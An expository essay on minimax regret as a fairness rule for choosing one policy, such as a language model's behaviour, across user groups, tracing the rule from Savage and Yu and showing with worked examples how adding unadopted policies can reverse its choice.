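# Minimax regret across user groups: why the choice depends on which policies are available

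## What regret means when one policy serves several groups

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing among options when no option is best from every point of view. An option's regret from one point of view is the gap between what it delivers and the best that any available option could have delivered from that point of view. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. In statistics, where the rule began around 1950, the points of view are possible states of the world, and one person makes the choice. When people use the rule as a standard of fairness, the points of view are groups who all have to live with the same decision.

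*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) considers a language model that writes summaries for three equally common types of user. One type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another has the reverse ranking, and the third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Whichever length the developer chooses, some users get less value than another length would have given them. The paper gives two reasons to use a single policy anyway. The system may be unable to tell which type a user belongs to, and personalisation may itself do harm, for instance where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

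Those reasons do not always apply. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) points out that a model used through an account has access to each user's settings and stored memory, so it can answer different people differently. In the paper's simplest example, there are two equally common types of user and two responses, and each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed lottery over the two responses yields an average utility of 1/2, while a system that identifies each user's type can give everyone 1. So some of the conflict between groups arises because the system lacks information about its users, and regret is a way of dividing up the conflict that remains.

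### The rule and a small example

A *policy* is one way a system could behave. A *group* is a set of users who are assumed to share one utility function. Real groups are never that uniform. Brodkey and colleagues let members differ and use the group's average. The *menu*, $M$, is the set of available policies, and $u_g(x)$ is the utility that group $g$ gets from policy $x$.

A group's *benchmark* is the highest utility it could get from any policy on the menu. The list of all the groups' benchmarks is the *ideal point*, which usually no single policy reaches. A group's *regret* under a policy is its benchmark minus the utility it gets from that policy. Minimax regret then tells the designer to choose $x$ in $M$ so as to minimise

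$$\max_{g}\left(\max_{y \in M} u_g(y) - u_g(x)\right).$$

The inner maximum is each group's benchmark, subtracting $u_g(x)$ from it gives the group's regret, and the outer maximum is the largest regret across groups. Regret is never negative because $x$ is itself on the menu, so the benchmark is at least $u_g(x)$. If some policy did reach the ideal point, every group would have zero regret under it, so that policy would minimize the maximum regret.

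It matters that each group has its own benchmark. *Leave No One Undermined* (2025) considers a planner who decides whom to treat but measures regret for a coarser population containing two subgroups, rather than for each subgroup. A rule that treats everybody can then have zero measured regret for both subgroups, even though the treatment badly hurts one of them.

Here are three policies and two groups, A and B:

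| Policy | Utility for A | Utility for B |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 6 |
| Q | 7 | 8 |
| R | 1 | 11 |

Suppose that only P and Q are on the menu. A's benchmark is 10, which it gets from P, and B's is 8, which it gets from Q, so the ideal point is (10, 8). The regrets are:

| Policy | Regret of A | Regret of B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Q | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Minimax regret picks policy P, whose maximum regret is 2, over policy Q, whose maximum regret is 3. A third policy, R, would be very good for group B and very bad for group A. R is currently unavailable, but just making it available would switch the choice from P to Q.

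A menu of just P and Q contains no lotteries over policies, so a designer who can randomise has a larger menu. Using P with probability 0.6 and Q with probability 0.4 gives A an expected utility of 8.8 and B one of 6.8. Each group is then 1.2 short of its benchmark, which is less than P's largest regret of 2. Randomising never changes the benchmarks, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. But it can change which policy minimises the largest regret, so the choice can depend on whether lotteries count as policies.

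### From states of the world to groups

The rule goes back to a 1951 article by the American statistician Leonard Savage, whose original problem did not involve groups. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) describes a person who must choose an act without knowing which of several states of the world is the true one and without assigning them probabilities. For each act and each state, he subtracts the act's income from the highest income any act could bring in that state. He recommends the act whose largest difference is smallest. Savage called the difference a "loss", while others already called it "regret", which he found too charged with emotion. Abraham Wald, whose minimax theory Savage was building on, had applied the rule to income itself, without comparing it to the best income possible in each state.

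Savage was cautious about defending minimax regret. He imagined an even-money bet, offered in the 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Almost anyone would bet against it, but a person following minimax regret would toss a coin to decide which side to take. Savage thought the rule was reasonable mainly when it could keep the largest loss small compared with what the other serious options put at risk.

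*Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021) gives a small example with one decision maker, three actions and three states. The middle columns show payoffs in dollars, which are also used as utilities here.

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| a2 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 9 |
| a3 | 4 | 18 | 7 | 12 |

The best payoffs in the three states are 10, 30 and 7. Action a2 falls short of them by 9, 0 and 6, so its largest regret is 9. No other available action has a smaller largest regret, so the minimax regret rule picks a2.

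If the columns stand for groups instead of states, the arithmetic is the same and a2 still wins, but choosing a2 means something different. For a single decision maker, a2 is a gamble in which the chance of getting 30 makes up for the chance of getting 1. With three groups, group 2 is certain to get 30, while groups 1 and 3 are certain to get 1 each, with no benefit from group 2's gain. Only one state will occur, but all three groups exist at once, and the people in each can ask why they get what they do.

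A theorem that depends only on the table of numbers still holds when user groups replace possible states of the world, because the table is the same. But an argument based on what a sensible person would accept for their own sake needs a new defence, because nobody in the group case is accepting anything purely for their own sake.

Savage also made a swap of this kind. His "group minimax rule" is for people who must act together and share one utility function but disagree about probabilities. His example is a jury, whose members in legal theory take their values from the law and differ only about the facts. Each member calculates how much expected utility an act would lose compared with the act that member thinks best, and the group chooses the act whose largest loss for any member is smallest. The formula looks the same as the earlier one, and he called the resemblance "really only a pun,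 though a fruitful one". User groups differ from the jury because their members may agree on every fact and still want different things.

One argument Savage gave for the group rule also applies unchanged to user groups. If the group with the largest loss objects to the chosen policy, it cannot name an alternative that would give every group a smaller loss than the one it is objecting to. In the example, B can object that it loses 2 under P, but A would lose 3 under the only other available policy.

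Savage's criticisms of the group rule also apply to user groups. He called the rule "flagrantly undemocratic" because the number of people who hold an opinion has no effect on its influence. Likewise, a user group of a thousand people has the same influence as one of ten million. Savage also saw that members might lie about their judgments to steer the result, and user groups could do so by exaggerating their losses. Finally, he doubted that people would stand by a disappointing bargain that they might have made but never did.

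### Distance from the utopia point

P. L. Yu came to the same formula from the other direction, starting with groups. Yu (1973), in *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, introduced a "utopia point" for a group of individuals and defined the "group regret" of a decision through a family of distance functions. Yu and Leitmann (1974), in *Compromise Solutions, Domination Structures, and Salukvadze's Solution*, set out the construction. The utopia point is the ideal point defined above. Writing $r_g$ for the regret of group $g$, the group regret of a policy is

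$$\left(\sum_g r_g^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p \ge 1,$$

and the recommended policy is the one that makes this distance smallest. At $p = 1$ the formula adds up the regrets. Since the benchmarks are the same whichever policy the designer picks, minimising total regret amounts to maximising total utility. At $p = 2$ it is ordinary straight-line distance. As $p$ grows, the largest regret counts for more and more of the total, and in the limit $p = \infty$ it is the only one that counts, which gives minimax regret.

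Mixtures of P and Q show how the choice moves with $p$:

| $p$ | Probability of P | Regret of A | Regret of B | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1.38 | 15.69 |
| ∞ | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 15.6 |

The largest regret falls from 2 to 1.2, and total utility falls from 16 to 15.6. Yu and Leitmann describe $p$ as balancing the group's total utility against individual regret. That description is sound for two groups under mild conditions, but much less reliable for more than two. Freimer and Yu (1976), in *Some New Results on Compromise Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, built an example to show that the two-member pattern hardly ever extends to larger groups.

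For any finite $p$, the recommended policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy on the menu is better for one group and at least as good for all the rest. At $p = \infty$, where only the largest regret counts, this can fail. Suppose the menu contains P, Q and a third policy that gives A 9 and B 6. The third policy's largest regret is 2, the same as P's, so the two tie under the formula alone, although P is better for A and no worse for B. Savage's remedy, which he called the principle of admissibility, is to discard any tied option that another beats in this way.

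Yu's original version also restricted the utopia point by taking each person's maximum only over decisions that leave nobody with negative utility, on the grounds that nobody would accept less. So which options should count toward the benchmark has been a question since the group version of the rule was introduced.

Machine-learning researchers now use the formula with groups in place of states. In *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) train one predictor for many groups, such as the patients of each of hundreds of kidney transplant centres. Their menu is every parameter value the predictor could have. They first find the parameters that fit each group best on its own, then look for a single set that minimizes the largest excess error of any group over its own best fit. They trace the idea to statistical decision theory. Brodkey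 and colleagues also compare each group with its own best feasible fixed lottery, but they use the ratio of the two utilities instead of the difference used in minimax regret.

### What has to be comparable between groups

Calling a regret of 3 for A worse than a regret of 2 for B means comparing A's utility with B's. This is a difficulty when groups want different things, unlike the members of Savage's jury, who shared one utility function. Yu and Leitmann concede that their method imposes such a comparison and that this will sometimes be unacceptable.

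Regret requires units of utility to be comparable across groups, but not levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of levels (whether A is at least as well off under one option as B is under another) from comparisons of units (how large A's gain from some change is relative to B's gain from some change). Units are comparable, and levels need not be, when a designer can multiply all the groups' utilities by the same positive number and add a different constant to each group's utilities without losing information.

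Adding a constant to one group's utilities doesn't change its regret. If B gets 100 more under every policy, P gives it 106 and Q gives it 108. B's benchmark also rises to 108, so its regret under P is still 2. Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number multiplies every regret by that number and leaves their order unchanged. But doubling only B's utilities raises its regret under P to 4 while A's regret under Q stays at 3, so the rule now picks Q. In Yu and Leitmann's terms, rescaling one party's utility has the same effect as giving that party a different weight. Minimax regret therefore needs utilities in comparable units, as does maximising their sum, while maximin needs comparable levels because it ranks policies by the lowest utility any group gets.

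Ignoring levels is convenient because nobody has to settle which group is better off overall. But it also means that which group is better off can never affect the choice. If A were rich and B destitute, the regrets would still be 3 and 2.

A ratio, like the one Brodkey and colleagues use, doesn't depend on the units of utility. Doubling all of B's utilities doubles both its benchmark and what it gets, so the ratio stays the same. But a ratio needs a meaningful zero. In the original numbers, B's benchmark is 1.33 times what it gets from P, and A's is 1.43 times what it gets from Q, so P has the smaller worst ratio. Adding 10 to both of A's utilities leaves the difference between them unchanged but lowers A's ratio under Q to 20/17, or about 1.18, so Q now has the smaller worst ratio.

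Data on human preferences mostly consist of choices between pairs of responses, and researchers usually assume that people pick the better response more reliably when the difference in utility is larger. Brodkey and colleagues assume that the same curve links utility differences to choices for every user. This gives all groups a common unit of utility, but the unit is based on how consistently people choose. If the members of one group simply click more carefully, their estimated utility differences will be larger, as if they cared more. And if people always picked the response they preferred, however slightly, we couldn't tell from their choices how much they preferred it.

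Another way to set the unit is to score each group's best policy 1 and its worst 0. If P and Q are the only policies available, each group then has a regret of 1 under the policy it likes less, so the two policies tie under minimax regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the moral objection that such scales treat a modest person content with cheap food as exactly as well off as someone whom only caviar satisfies.

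Utility levels are even harder to infer from such data. Adding a constant to the utility that one type of user gets from every response does not change the predicted choices. This helps explain a theorem of Shirali and colleagues about rules that score a response using only the rewards each user type assigns to it. Under weak assumptions, the only such rules that rank responses identically under every set of rewards that fits the preference data are weighted sums (plus a constant), which excludes maximin. They conclude that the average reward is the natural target. The theorem is no argument against minimax regret, which it does not cover, because a group's regret under one policy depends on the utility the group would get from others, and added constants cancel when the benchmark is subtracted. A designer would still need to know which comparisons came from which group to work out the separate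 benchmarks.

### Other things called regret

In online learning, a system makes a series of decisions and improves as it goes. Its regret is the total amount by which it has done worse so far than some comparator, often the best fixed rule in hindsight. Regret can be negative, because a system that adapts can outperform every fixed rule. In experiments on medical costs, *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* (2023) reports negative and falling regret for every age group and for both sexes. The comparator may also use information that the system lacks. *High-Dimensional Linear Bandits under Stochastic Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) defines one regret against an oracle that is given each customer's group, and another against an oracle that has to estimate it.

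Regret of this sort comes largely from missing information, and good algorithms keep it growing slowly as data accumulate. The regret in the P and Q example remains even when the designer knows every number in the table, so more data would not reduce it. It arises because the groups want different things.

Psychologists and economists also use "regret" for a feeling. In regret theory, proposed in 1982 by David Bell and by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, people anticipate how bad they will feel on learning that another choice would have turned out better, and they take that into account when choosing. As Bonanno notes, the theory starts from known probabilities and compares actions by their expected regret, whereas Savage's rule uses no probabilities and compares actions by their largest regret.

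For groups of users, regret is the difference between two utilities, so B is 2 short of its benchmark under P whether or not anyone in B ever hears of Q. If regret is instead a feeling, it depends on what people find out. Bonanno reworks the three-action example for someone who sees only the payoff and never directly learns which state obtained. A person who takes a1 and receives 10 cannot tell whether a2 would have brought 30 or 1, and so, on Bonanno's account, has nothing definite to regret. The choice then moves from a2 to a1. Savage disliked the word "regret" partly because it suggests that the person who bears the loss must learn of it.

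## Why adding a policy nobody adopts can change the choice

Adding a policy can raise a group's benchmark, and with it the group's regret under every existing policy, even if nobody adopts the new one. This can change which existing policy minimax regret picks. Many theories of choice rule this out by requiring the *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), but people use that name for two different conditions.

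### Two conditions called IIA

*Choice consistency* requires that if a rule picks policy $x$ from a menu, it still picks $x$ after the designer deletes some of the other policies. A diner breaks this condition by choosing apple pie over blueberry, then switching to blueberry after hearing that there is also cherry. The statistician Herman Chernoff stated the condition in 1954 and used it to criticize minimax regret. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen later named it property α.

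*Arrow's condition* concerns rankings of one fixed menu of options. Kenneth Arrow was studying how to combine many people's rankings into a single social ranking, and he required the social comparison of any two alternatives to depend only on how individuals compare those two (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*). *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that uses numerical costs. If each person's cost from $x$ and cost from $y$ stay the same, the ranking of $x$ and $y$ must stay the same, whatever happens to the costs of other options.

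Neither condition implies the other. A designer might add up utilities when there are two policies to choose from and use maximin when there are more. On any one menu, the ranking of P and Q then depends only on what P and Q give people, so Arrow's condition holds. But choice consistency fails, because the designer picks P over Q when only those two are available (a total of 16 against 15) and picks Q when R is added (a lowest utility of 7, against 6 and 1). Another designer might calculate everyone's benchmark once from a fixed list of policies and keep those benchmarks whichever policies on the list are available. All the choices then follow a single ranking, so choice consistency holds. But Arrow's condition fails, because a change in what B gets from a third policy on the list can change B's benchmark and reverse the ranking of P and Q.

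Ordinary minimax regret, which recalculates the benchmarks for each menu, fails both.

### What R does to the choice between P and Q

In the opening example, minimax regret picks P from a menu of just P and Q. Adding R raises B's benchmark from 8 to 11 and leaves A's at 10:

| Policy | Utility for A | Utility for B | Regret of A | Regret of B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
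| Q | 7 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| R | 1 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Minimax regret now picks Q, so A gets 7 instead of 10 even though nobody adopts R. Removing R makes the rule pick P again, so the rule fails choice consistency. It also fails Arrow's condition. If all three policies stay available but R gives B 7 instead of 11, B's benchmark drops to 8 and P ranks above Q again, although P and Q give everyone the same as before.

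Adding R raises B's regret by 3 under both P and Q. This would not change the ranking of P and Q if the rule summed the regrets, but the rule compares policies only by their largest regret. Under P, B's regret was already the largest, so the maximum rises by 3. Under Q, A's regret was the largest, and B's rises from 0 to 3, which only matches A's, so the maximum stays the same.

A less extreme policy than R could also stop P from winning. A always has more regret under Q than under P, and B always has more under P than under Q, so the choice between P and Q depends on whether B's regret under P, $b-6$, is smaller than A's regret under Q, $a-7$, where $a$ and $b$ are the benchmarks of A and B. P therefore beats Q when $b < a-1$. With A's benchmark at 10, any new policy that gives B more than 9 stops P from winning. A new policy that is not strictly best for any group changes no benchmark,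 so it cannot affect the choice unless it wins. This fact underlies one of the axioms for minimax regret.

Maximin picks Q and adding up utilities picks P, whether or not R is available. So the problem comes from measuring the worst-off group's position against the other available policies, not from caring about that group.

*Choice Structures in Games* (Galeazzi and Marti, 2023) makes the same comparison for one decision maker. Its player, Ida, has four actions and puts the chance that her opponent will play "r" between 25% and 100%. Three of her actions, u, m and c, tie for the lowest maximum expected regret, which is 3. Removing u lowers the best payoff she could get against the move other than "r" from 5 to 3. The maximum expected regret of c then drops to 1.5, while that of m stays at 3, so c becomes the only choice. If Ida maximised her lowest expected payoff instead, removing an action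 would never reorder the others. The calculation carries over to two groups if a range of possible weights on the groups replaces Ida's range of probabilities.

In *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, Zachary (2016) noted that under minimax regret the preference between two decisions depends, "somewhat illogically", on which other decisions are available. At the time, planners were using the rule to decide how much electricity capacity Great Britain should buy.

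### Proposing policies in order to lose

Suppose B's advocates proposed R. The designer rejects R but switches from P to Q, which raises B's payoff from 6 to 8. A's advocates can respond by proposing a policy S that gives A 13 and B nothing. B's advocates can then propose a policy T that gives B 15 and A nothing.

| Menu | Benchmarks of A and B | Largest regret under P | Largest regret under Q | Choice |
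|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q | 10, 8 | 2 | 3 | P |
| P, Q, R | 10, 11 | 5 | 3 | Q |
| P, Q, R, S | 13, 11 | 5 | 6 | P |
| P, Q, R, S, T | 13, 15 | 9 | 7 | Q |

The designer never adopts R, S or T, because each one's largest regret is at least 9 and exceeds the winner's on every menu that contains it. Adding one of these policies affects the choice only by changing the gap between the two groups' benchmarks, and the choice favors the group whose benchmark rose last.

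Proposing such a policy is also safe for the group that does it. Suppose B's advocates add a policy that raises B's benchmark and nobody else's. If the rule chooses the new policy, B gets more than any other policy could give it. If the rule chooses an old policy, B gets at least as much as before, provided the original choice was not a tie. To see why, suppose the rule moved from its old choice $x$ to an old policy $y$ that gives B less. B's regret is higher under $y$ than under $x$, so $y$ can do as well as $x$ only if the largest regret under $x$ belongs to some other group. The new policy did not change that group's regret, so the largest regret under $x$ is the same as before, and the largest regret under $y$ has not fallen. So $y$ was at least as good as $x$ before the addition, and $x$ was at best tied.

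Savage worried that people might exaggerate their losses, but the choice can be manipulated even when every number in the table is true and R, S and T are all policies the designer could really adopt. Hall and colleagues point out that the designer can also manipulate it by choosing which losing policies to include in the comparison.

Adding R still changes the choice when lotteries are allowed. Before R is available, the rule chooses a mixture of 60% P and 40% Q, which leaves each group 1.2 short. Once R is available, the rule chooses Q alone, which leaves each group 3 short. A lottery over the three policies could beat Q only by giving A more than 7 and B more than 8. The first requires P to have more than twice the probability of R, and the second requires P to have less than one and a half times the probability of R, so no lottery can do both. Adding R therefore cuts the probability of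 P from 0.6 to 0, even though R gets no probability itself. If A's advocates then add S, the rule returns to exactly 60% P and 40% Q, with each group 4.2 short.

### How far a proposal can move the choice

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, prove that this sort of manipulation is possible on almost any menu. Their proofs concern one planner facing several future scenarios, but they use only the table of costs, so they also apply to user groups once utilities replace costs.

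Their Lemma 1, in group terms, applies to a finite menu without lotteries and at least two groups. If policy $y$ is strictly better for some group $k$ than every other policy on the menu, then there is a policy $z$ such that minimax regret picks $y$ once the designer adds $z$.

To prove this, let $L$ be larger than any group's regret from any policy on the current menu. Let $z$ give group $k$ $L$ more than $y$ does, and give every other group $L+1$ less than its benchmark.

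Group $k$'s benchmark is now $u_k(y)+L$, so its regret under $y$ is $L$. Its regret under every other old policy is more than $L$, because those policies give it less than $y$ does. The other groups' benchmarks have not changed, so their regrets under $y$ are still below $L$, and the maximum regret under $y$ is $L$. Under $z$, every group except $k$ has regret $L+1$. So $y$ has the smallest maximum regret, and minimax regret picks it.

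Anderson and Zachary use a slightly different $z$. Their printed proof misses some cases because it assumes that the regrets under $y$ in the other scenarios stay below a bound that they can exceed. The choice of $z$ above fixes the proof.

We can apply the lemma to R, which gives A 1 out of a possible 10 and has by far the largest regret of the three policies. R is strictly best for B, and the largest regret on the menu of P, Q and R is 9, so we take $L = 10$. The new policy $z$ gives B 21 and A −1. This raises B's benchmark to 21, and the largest regrets become 15 for P, 13 for Q, 10 for R and 11 for $z$, so the designer adopts R.

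If the designer can randomise, R no longer wins, but this does not help A. The rule then mixes P with $z$, the policy B's advocates put forward, and chooses $z$ with a probability of about 0.58 even though it gives A a negative payoff. A's expected payoff is about 3.7 and B's is about 14.7.

A group can change the choice this way only if it can find a suitable $z$. The lemma allows $z$ to have any utilities, but in practice there may be no policy that makes B much happier than the existing ones do. If utilities have a maximum, a group whose benchmark has reached it can't raise the benchmark further. Still, the first reversal needed only a policy that gave B slightly more than 9, and the rule gives both groups a reason to look for such policies.

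National Grid in Britain has used minimax regret in its yearly decisions about which network projects to start. Anderson and Zachary were concerned that firms might be able to game a planner who compares their projects this way. They consider measuring each option against the mean or median of the available options instead of the best. Lemma 1 still holds with the mean but fails with the median, which doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying options are.

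Even when shortfalls are measured from each group's median utility, the choice still depends on which policies are available. With only P and Q, the medians are 8.5 for A and 7 for B. P's largest shortfall is 1 and Q's is 1.5, so P wins. Adding R changes the medians to 7 and 8, and Q wins because neither group has a shortfall under it. Raising B's utility under R from 11 to 1,000 would not move the medians any further. But B's advocates could instead propose many policies like R, since enough of them would also move the medians.

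### Only weighted sums escape

Perhaps some other way of combining regrets would avoid the problem. Anderson and Zachary's Lemma 2 closes off most of the possibilities. It uses Arrow's condition. Suppose that a rule ranks policies by some function $f$ of the groups' regrets,

$$f\big(r_1(x), \dots, r_n(x)\big),$$

where a lower value is better. Suppose that $f$ is continuous, that it never falls when a group's regret rises, and that it is not constant (Anderson and Zachary leave this last condition unstated). If there are at least three policies and the rule satisfies Arrow's condition, then there are weights $w_g \ge 0$, not all zero, such that the rule ranks policies exactly as the weighted sum $\sum_g w_g u_g(x)$ does.

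The proof turns on what a third policy can do to the regrets of the other two. Let $r$ be the list of regrets under $x$, and $s$ the list under $x'$. By changing what group 1 gets from a third policy, we can move group 1's benchmark and so add the same amount to its regret under $x$ and under $x'$. We can do this for every group, with a different amount for each. None of it changes what $x$ and $x'$ give anyone, so by Arrow's condition the ranking of $x$ and $x'$ must survive. In symbols, if $f(r) < f(s)$, then

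$$f(r+a) < f(s+a)$$

for every list of amounts $a$ that leaves all the regrets non-negative. Ties must also stay ties.

The rule's indifference curves must therefore be straight. Suppose that $r$ and $r+d$ are equally good. Then the point halfway between them is equally good. If it were worse than $r$, adding $d/2$ to both would make $r+d$ worse than the halfway point, and so worse than $r$, which contradicts the tie. If it were better than $r$, the same step would make $r+d$ better than $r$. The argument also works for thirds, quarters and any other equal steps, including steps past $r+d$ as long as the regrets stay non-negative. By continuity, the points between the steps are equally good as well.

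The indifference curves are also parallel, because adding $a$ to every point on one of them gives another. We still need to show that they are whole lines and not isolated points. Since $f$ is not constant, some small change $d$ makes things worse, and the opposite change $-d$ makes them better. With two groups, if we rotate $d$ gradually until it becomes $-d$, then by continuity some direction along the way makes no difference, and the indifference lines run in that direction. With $n$ groups, the same argument gives flat sets of dimension $n-1$, because we could rotate $d$ to $-d$ without passing through a smaller set.

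A rule whose indifference sets are flat and parallel depends only on a weighted sum of the regrets. The weights cannot be negative, since more regret is never better. As with Yu's distance at $p=1$, the benchmarks add the same constant to every policy's sum, so the rule ranks policies by a weighted sum of their utilities.

So a rule built on regret can satisfy Arrow's condition only if the benchmarks don't affect how it ranks the policies. In Yu's family of distances, only $p=1$ meets the condition. At $p=2$, adding R raises P's distance from 2 to 5 and Q's from 3 to about 4.2, so the choice moves from P to Q, as it does under minimax regret. At $p=1$, adding R raises both totals by 3, from 2 to 5 for P and from 3 to 6 for Q, so P is still chosen.

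Lemma 2 is about rankings, but its conclusion extends to choice consistency for any rule that rejects a policy whenever one group's regret is large enough. All of Yu's rules do this. Under such a rule, we can raise any group's benchmark by adding a policy that is so bad for another group that it can't be chosen. So whenever a change in benchmarks reverses the ranking of two policies, we can build a pair of menus on which the choice changes too.

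For Anderson and Zachary's single planner, the weights act as probabilities, and a planner who satisfies the condition behaves like someone minimising expected cost. With groups, the weights instead represent how much each group matters. The lemma doesn't determine whether that should depend on the group's size, its needs or something else, so someone has to decide.

Hall and colleagues report a related theorem that is stated directly for groups and doesn't presuppose regret. Suppose a designer can compare units of utility between groups but not levels, and wants a complete ranking of at least three options. The ranking must satisfy Arrow's condition and continuity, and must put one option above another whenever every group prefers it. Then it has to rank options by a weighted sum of the groups' utilities. Minimax regret also compares only units, and it meets the other requirements on any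 given menu, so it must violate Arrow's condition. Maximin can satisfy the condition because it compares levels.

A weighted sum avoids menu dependence only if its weights stay fixed. Hall and colleagues give an example with two people and three options. The designer divides each person's costs by the range of that person's costs across the menu, then adds the results. Options $x$ and $y$ cost the two people (2, 4) and (4, 2), and a third option $z$ costs each of them 3, so $x$ and $y$ tie. If the costs of $z$ change to (1, 8), the ranges grow from 2 and 2 to 3 and 6. The totals for $x$ and $y$ become 4/3 and 5/3, and $x$ now has the lowest total. A designer who scores each group's best policy 1 and its worst 0 therefore reintroduces menu dependence, even if the rule itself is a plain sum.

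Fixed weights also have a drawback. If A's advocates propose a policy that gives A 17 and B nothing, minimax regret rejects it, but the unweighted sum adopts it because 17 is more than P's total of 16. Both forms of IIA protect a group from the effect of adding policies that aren't adopted, but not from an extreme policy that is adopted.

### Choice as compromise

The economist Klaus Nehring defended choices that depend on the whole menu of options in *A Theory of Rational Choice under Ignorance* (2000). He was writing about one person who cannot settle on a single set of probabilities, and he proposed a rule other than minimax regret. His central idea was that the best choice is a compromise among competing claims and need not win a series of pairwise comparisons. That idea suits groups at least as well, though the claims then belong to people rather than to different ways of judging the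 odds.

Applied to minimax regret, the defence has three premises. First, each group has a claim on the decision, and the claim is stronger the further the decision leaves the group below what it could have had. Second, what a group could have had depends on which policies are available. Third, the right choice is the one that best balances these claims. If all three are true, R was relevant even though nobody adopted it. Without R, B could have had at most 8. With R available, B could have had 11, so leaving B with 6 became harder to justify.

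I find no mistake in the logic.

The weak point is the premise that a group has a claim to whatever some available policy would have given it. A bankruptcy court balances claims in roughly this way. If one creditor turns out to have lent more, the others get less back, even though nobody is repaid in full. But the court first checks that the debt is real. B could have had 11 only under a policy that left A with 1, and it isn't obvious that B was entitled to 11.

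Manipulation makes the difficulty worse. The strength of B's claim depends on R being on the menu, and the premises don't distinguish a policy the designer came across from one B's advocates submitted to strengthen that claim, with no intention that it be adopted. The issue hardly arises in Nehring's original setting, which involves different ways of judging the odds rather than groups that can submit policies themselves or through advocates.

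A defender of minimax regret can accept some of the reversals. When R and S are both on the menu, each benchmark is 3 higher than at the start and the rule returns to its original choice, as a compromise should when both claims grow equally. The example built from Lemma 1 is much harder to accept. There the rule chooses R, which gives A 1 and B 11, because someone has proposed a policy that would give B 21. Anyone who calls that a fair compromise has to believe that B had a claim to 21. A defender who doesn't believe this has to limit which policies can create claims, for example by having the designer fix the benchmarks in advance. The defence then no longer supports counting every policy on the menu.

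### Menus that carry information

Sen (1993) answers the charge of inconsistency in *Internal Consistency of Choice* by arguing that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. For example, a polite guest may leave the last apple in a basket but take the same apple when there is another beside it. The guest breaks choice consistency while always following the norm of not taking the last apple.

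A designer who uses minimax regret can similarly say that they keep the largest shortfall as small as possible on every menu, and that this single aim leads them to choose P from one menu and Q from another. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that breaking choice consistency is irrational in itself. But it doesn't show that the aim is a good one, and B's advocates can exploit even a designer who always follows it.

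Some philosophers reply to Sen that the guest's options have changed, because taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. On their view, the inconsistency disappears once the acts are fully described. Someone could likewise say that "P when B could have had 11" is a different policy from "P when B could have had 8". But if every change of menu creates new policies, no policy ever appears on two menus, and choice consistency no longer rules anything out. The reply is more useful if members of B really are worse off under P because they know about R. In that case P's utility for B is no longer 6, and the designer should change that number, which maximin and weighted sums would also use.

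Sen also pointed out that a chooser can learn about one option from the other options on the menu. In his example, a person would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would decline and go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The person learns from the offer of cocaine what tea at that house might be like.

A new policy can also give us information about the groups. Delemazure, Lang and Pierczyński show in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives under the Lens of Pairwise Distortion* that, in several settings, people's preferences about additional alternatives help to estimate which of two options has the higher social welfare. For instance, if we know only how people rank policies, learning that someone places ten others between P and Q may suggest that they care a lot about the difference between the two.

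In the example with R, however, the designer already knows what P and Q give each group, and adding R doesn't change that. Minimax regret switches to Q anyway. When utilities are uncertain, R might be a reason to revise the estimates for P and Q, but then the revised estimates should determine the choice, and they could favour either policy. Minimax regret instead always counts a higher benchmark for B in B's favour.

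The information is also less useful when the person supplying it wants a particular result. The guest learns something from the offer of cocaine because the host presumably wasn't trying to get rid of the guest. But when B's advocates propose R knowing that the designer will reject it, the proposal is mainly evidence that they prefer Q to P, which the designer already knew.

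## Cycles, bundled decisions and the drawing of group boundaries

A designer could prevent B's advocates from gaining by proposing R by forbidding additions to the menu. But the choice could still depend on the order in which the designer compares policies, whether they make related decisions together, how users are sorted into groups, and the units of each group's utility. Maximin and weighted sums have some of these problems too.

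### Cycles

Here are three policies and three groups:

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose only X and Y are available. Under X, group 2 falls 2 short of its benchmark and group 3 falls 1 short. Under Y, group 1 falls 3 short. Minimax regret therefore picks X. The other two pairs follow the same pattern with the groups rotated, so the rule picks Y over Z and Z over X.

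When only two policies are available, each group has zero regret under the one it prefers, and its regret under the other is the difference between the two for that group. Minimax regret therefore chooses the policy preferred by the group with the largest difference. It chooses X over Y because of group 1, Y over Z because of group 2, and Z over X because of group 3. If the groups are equally large, majority voting also cycles, but in the opposite direction, because in each pair the other two groups outvote the group with the largest difference. For example, groups 2 and 3 outvote group 1 and choose Y over X.

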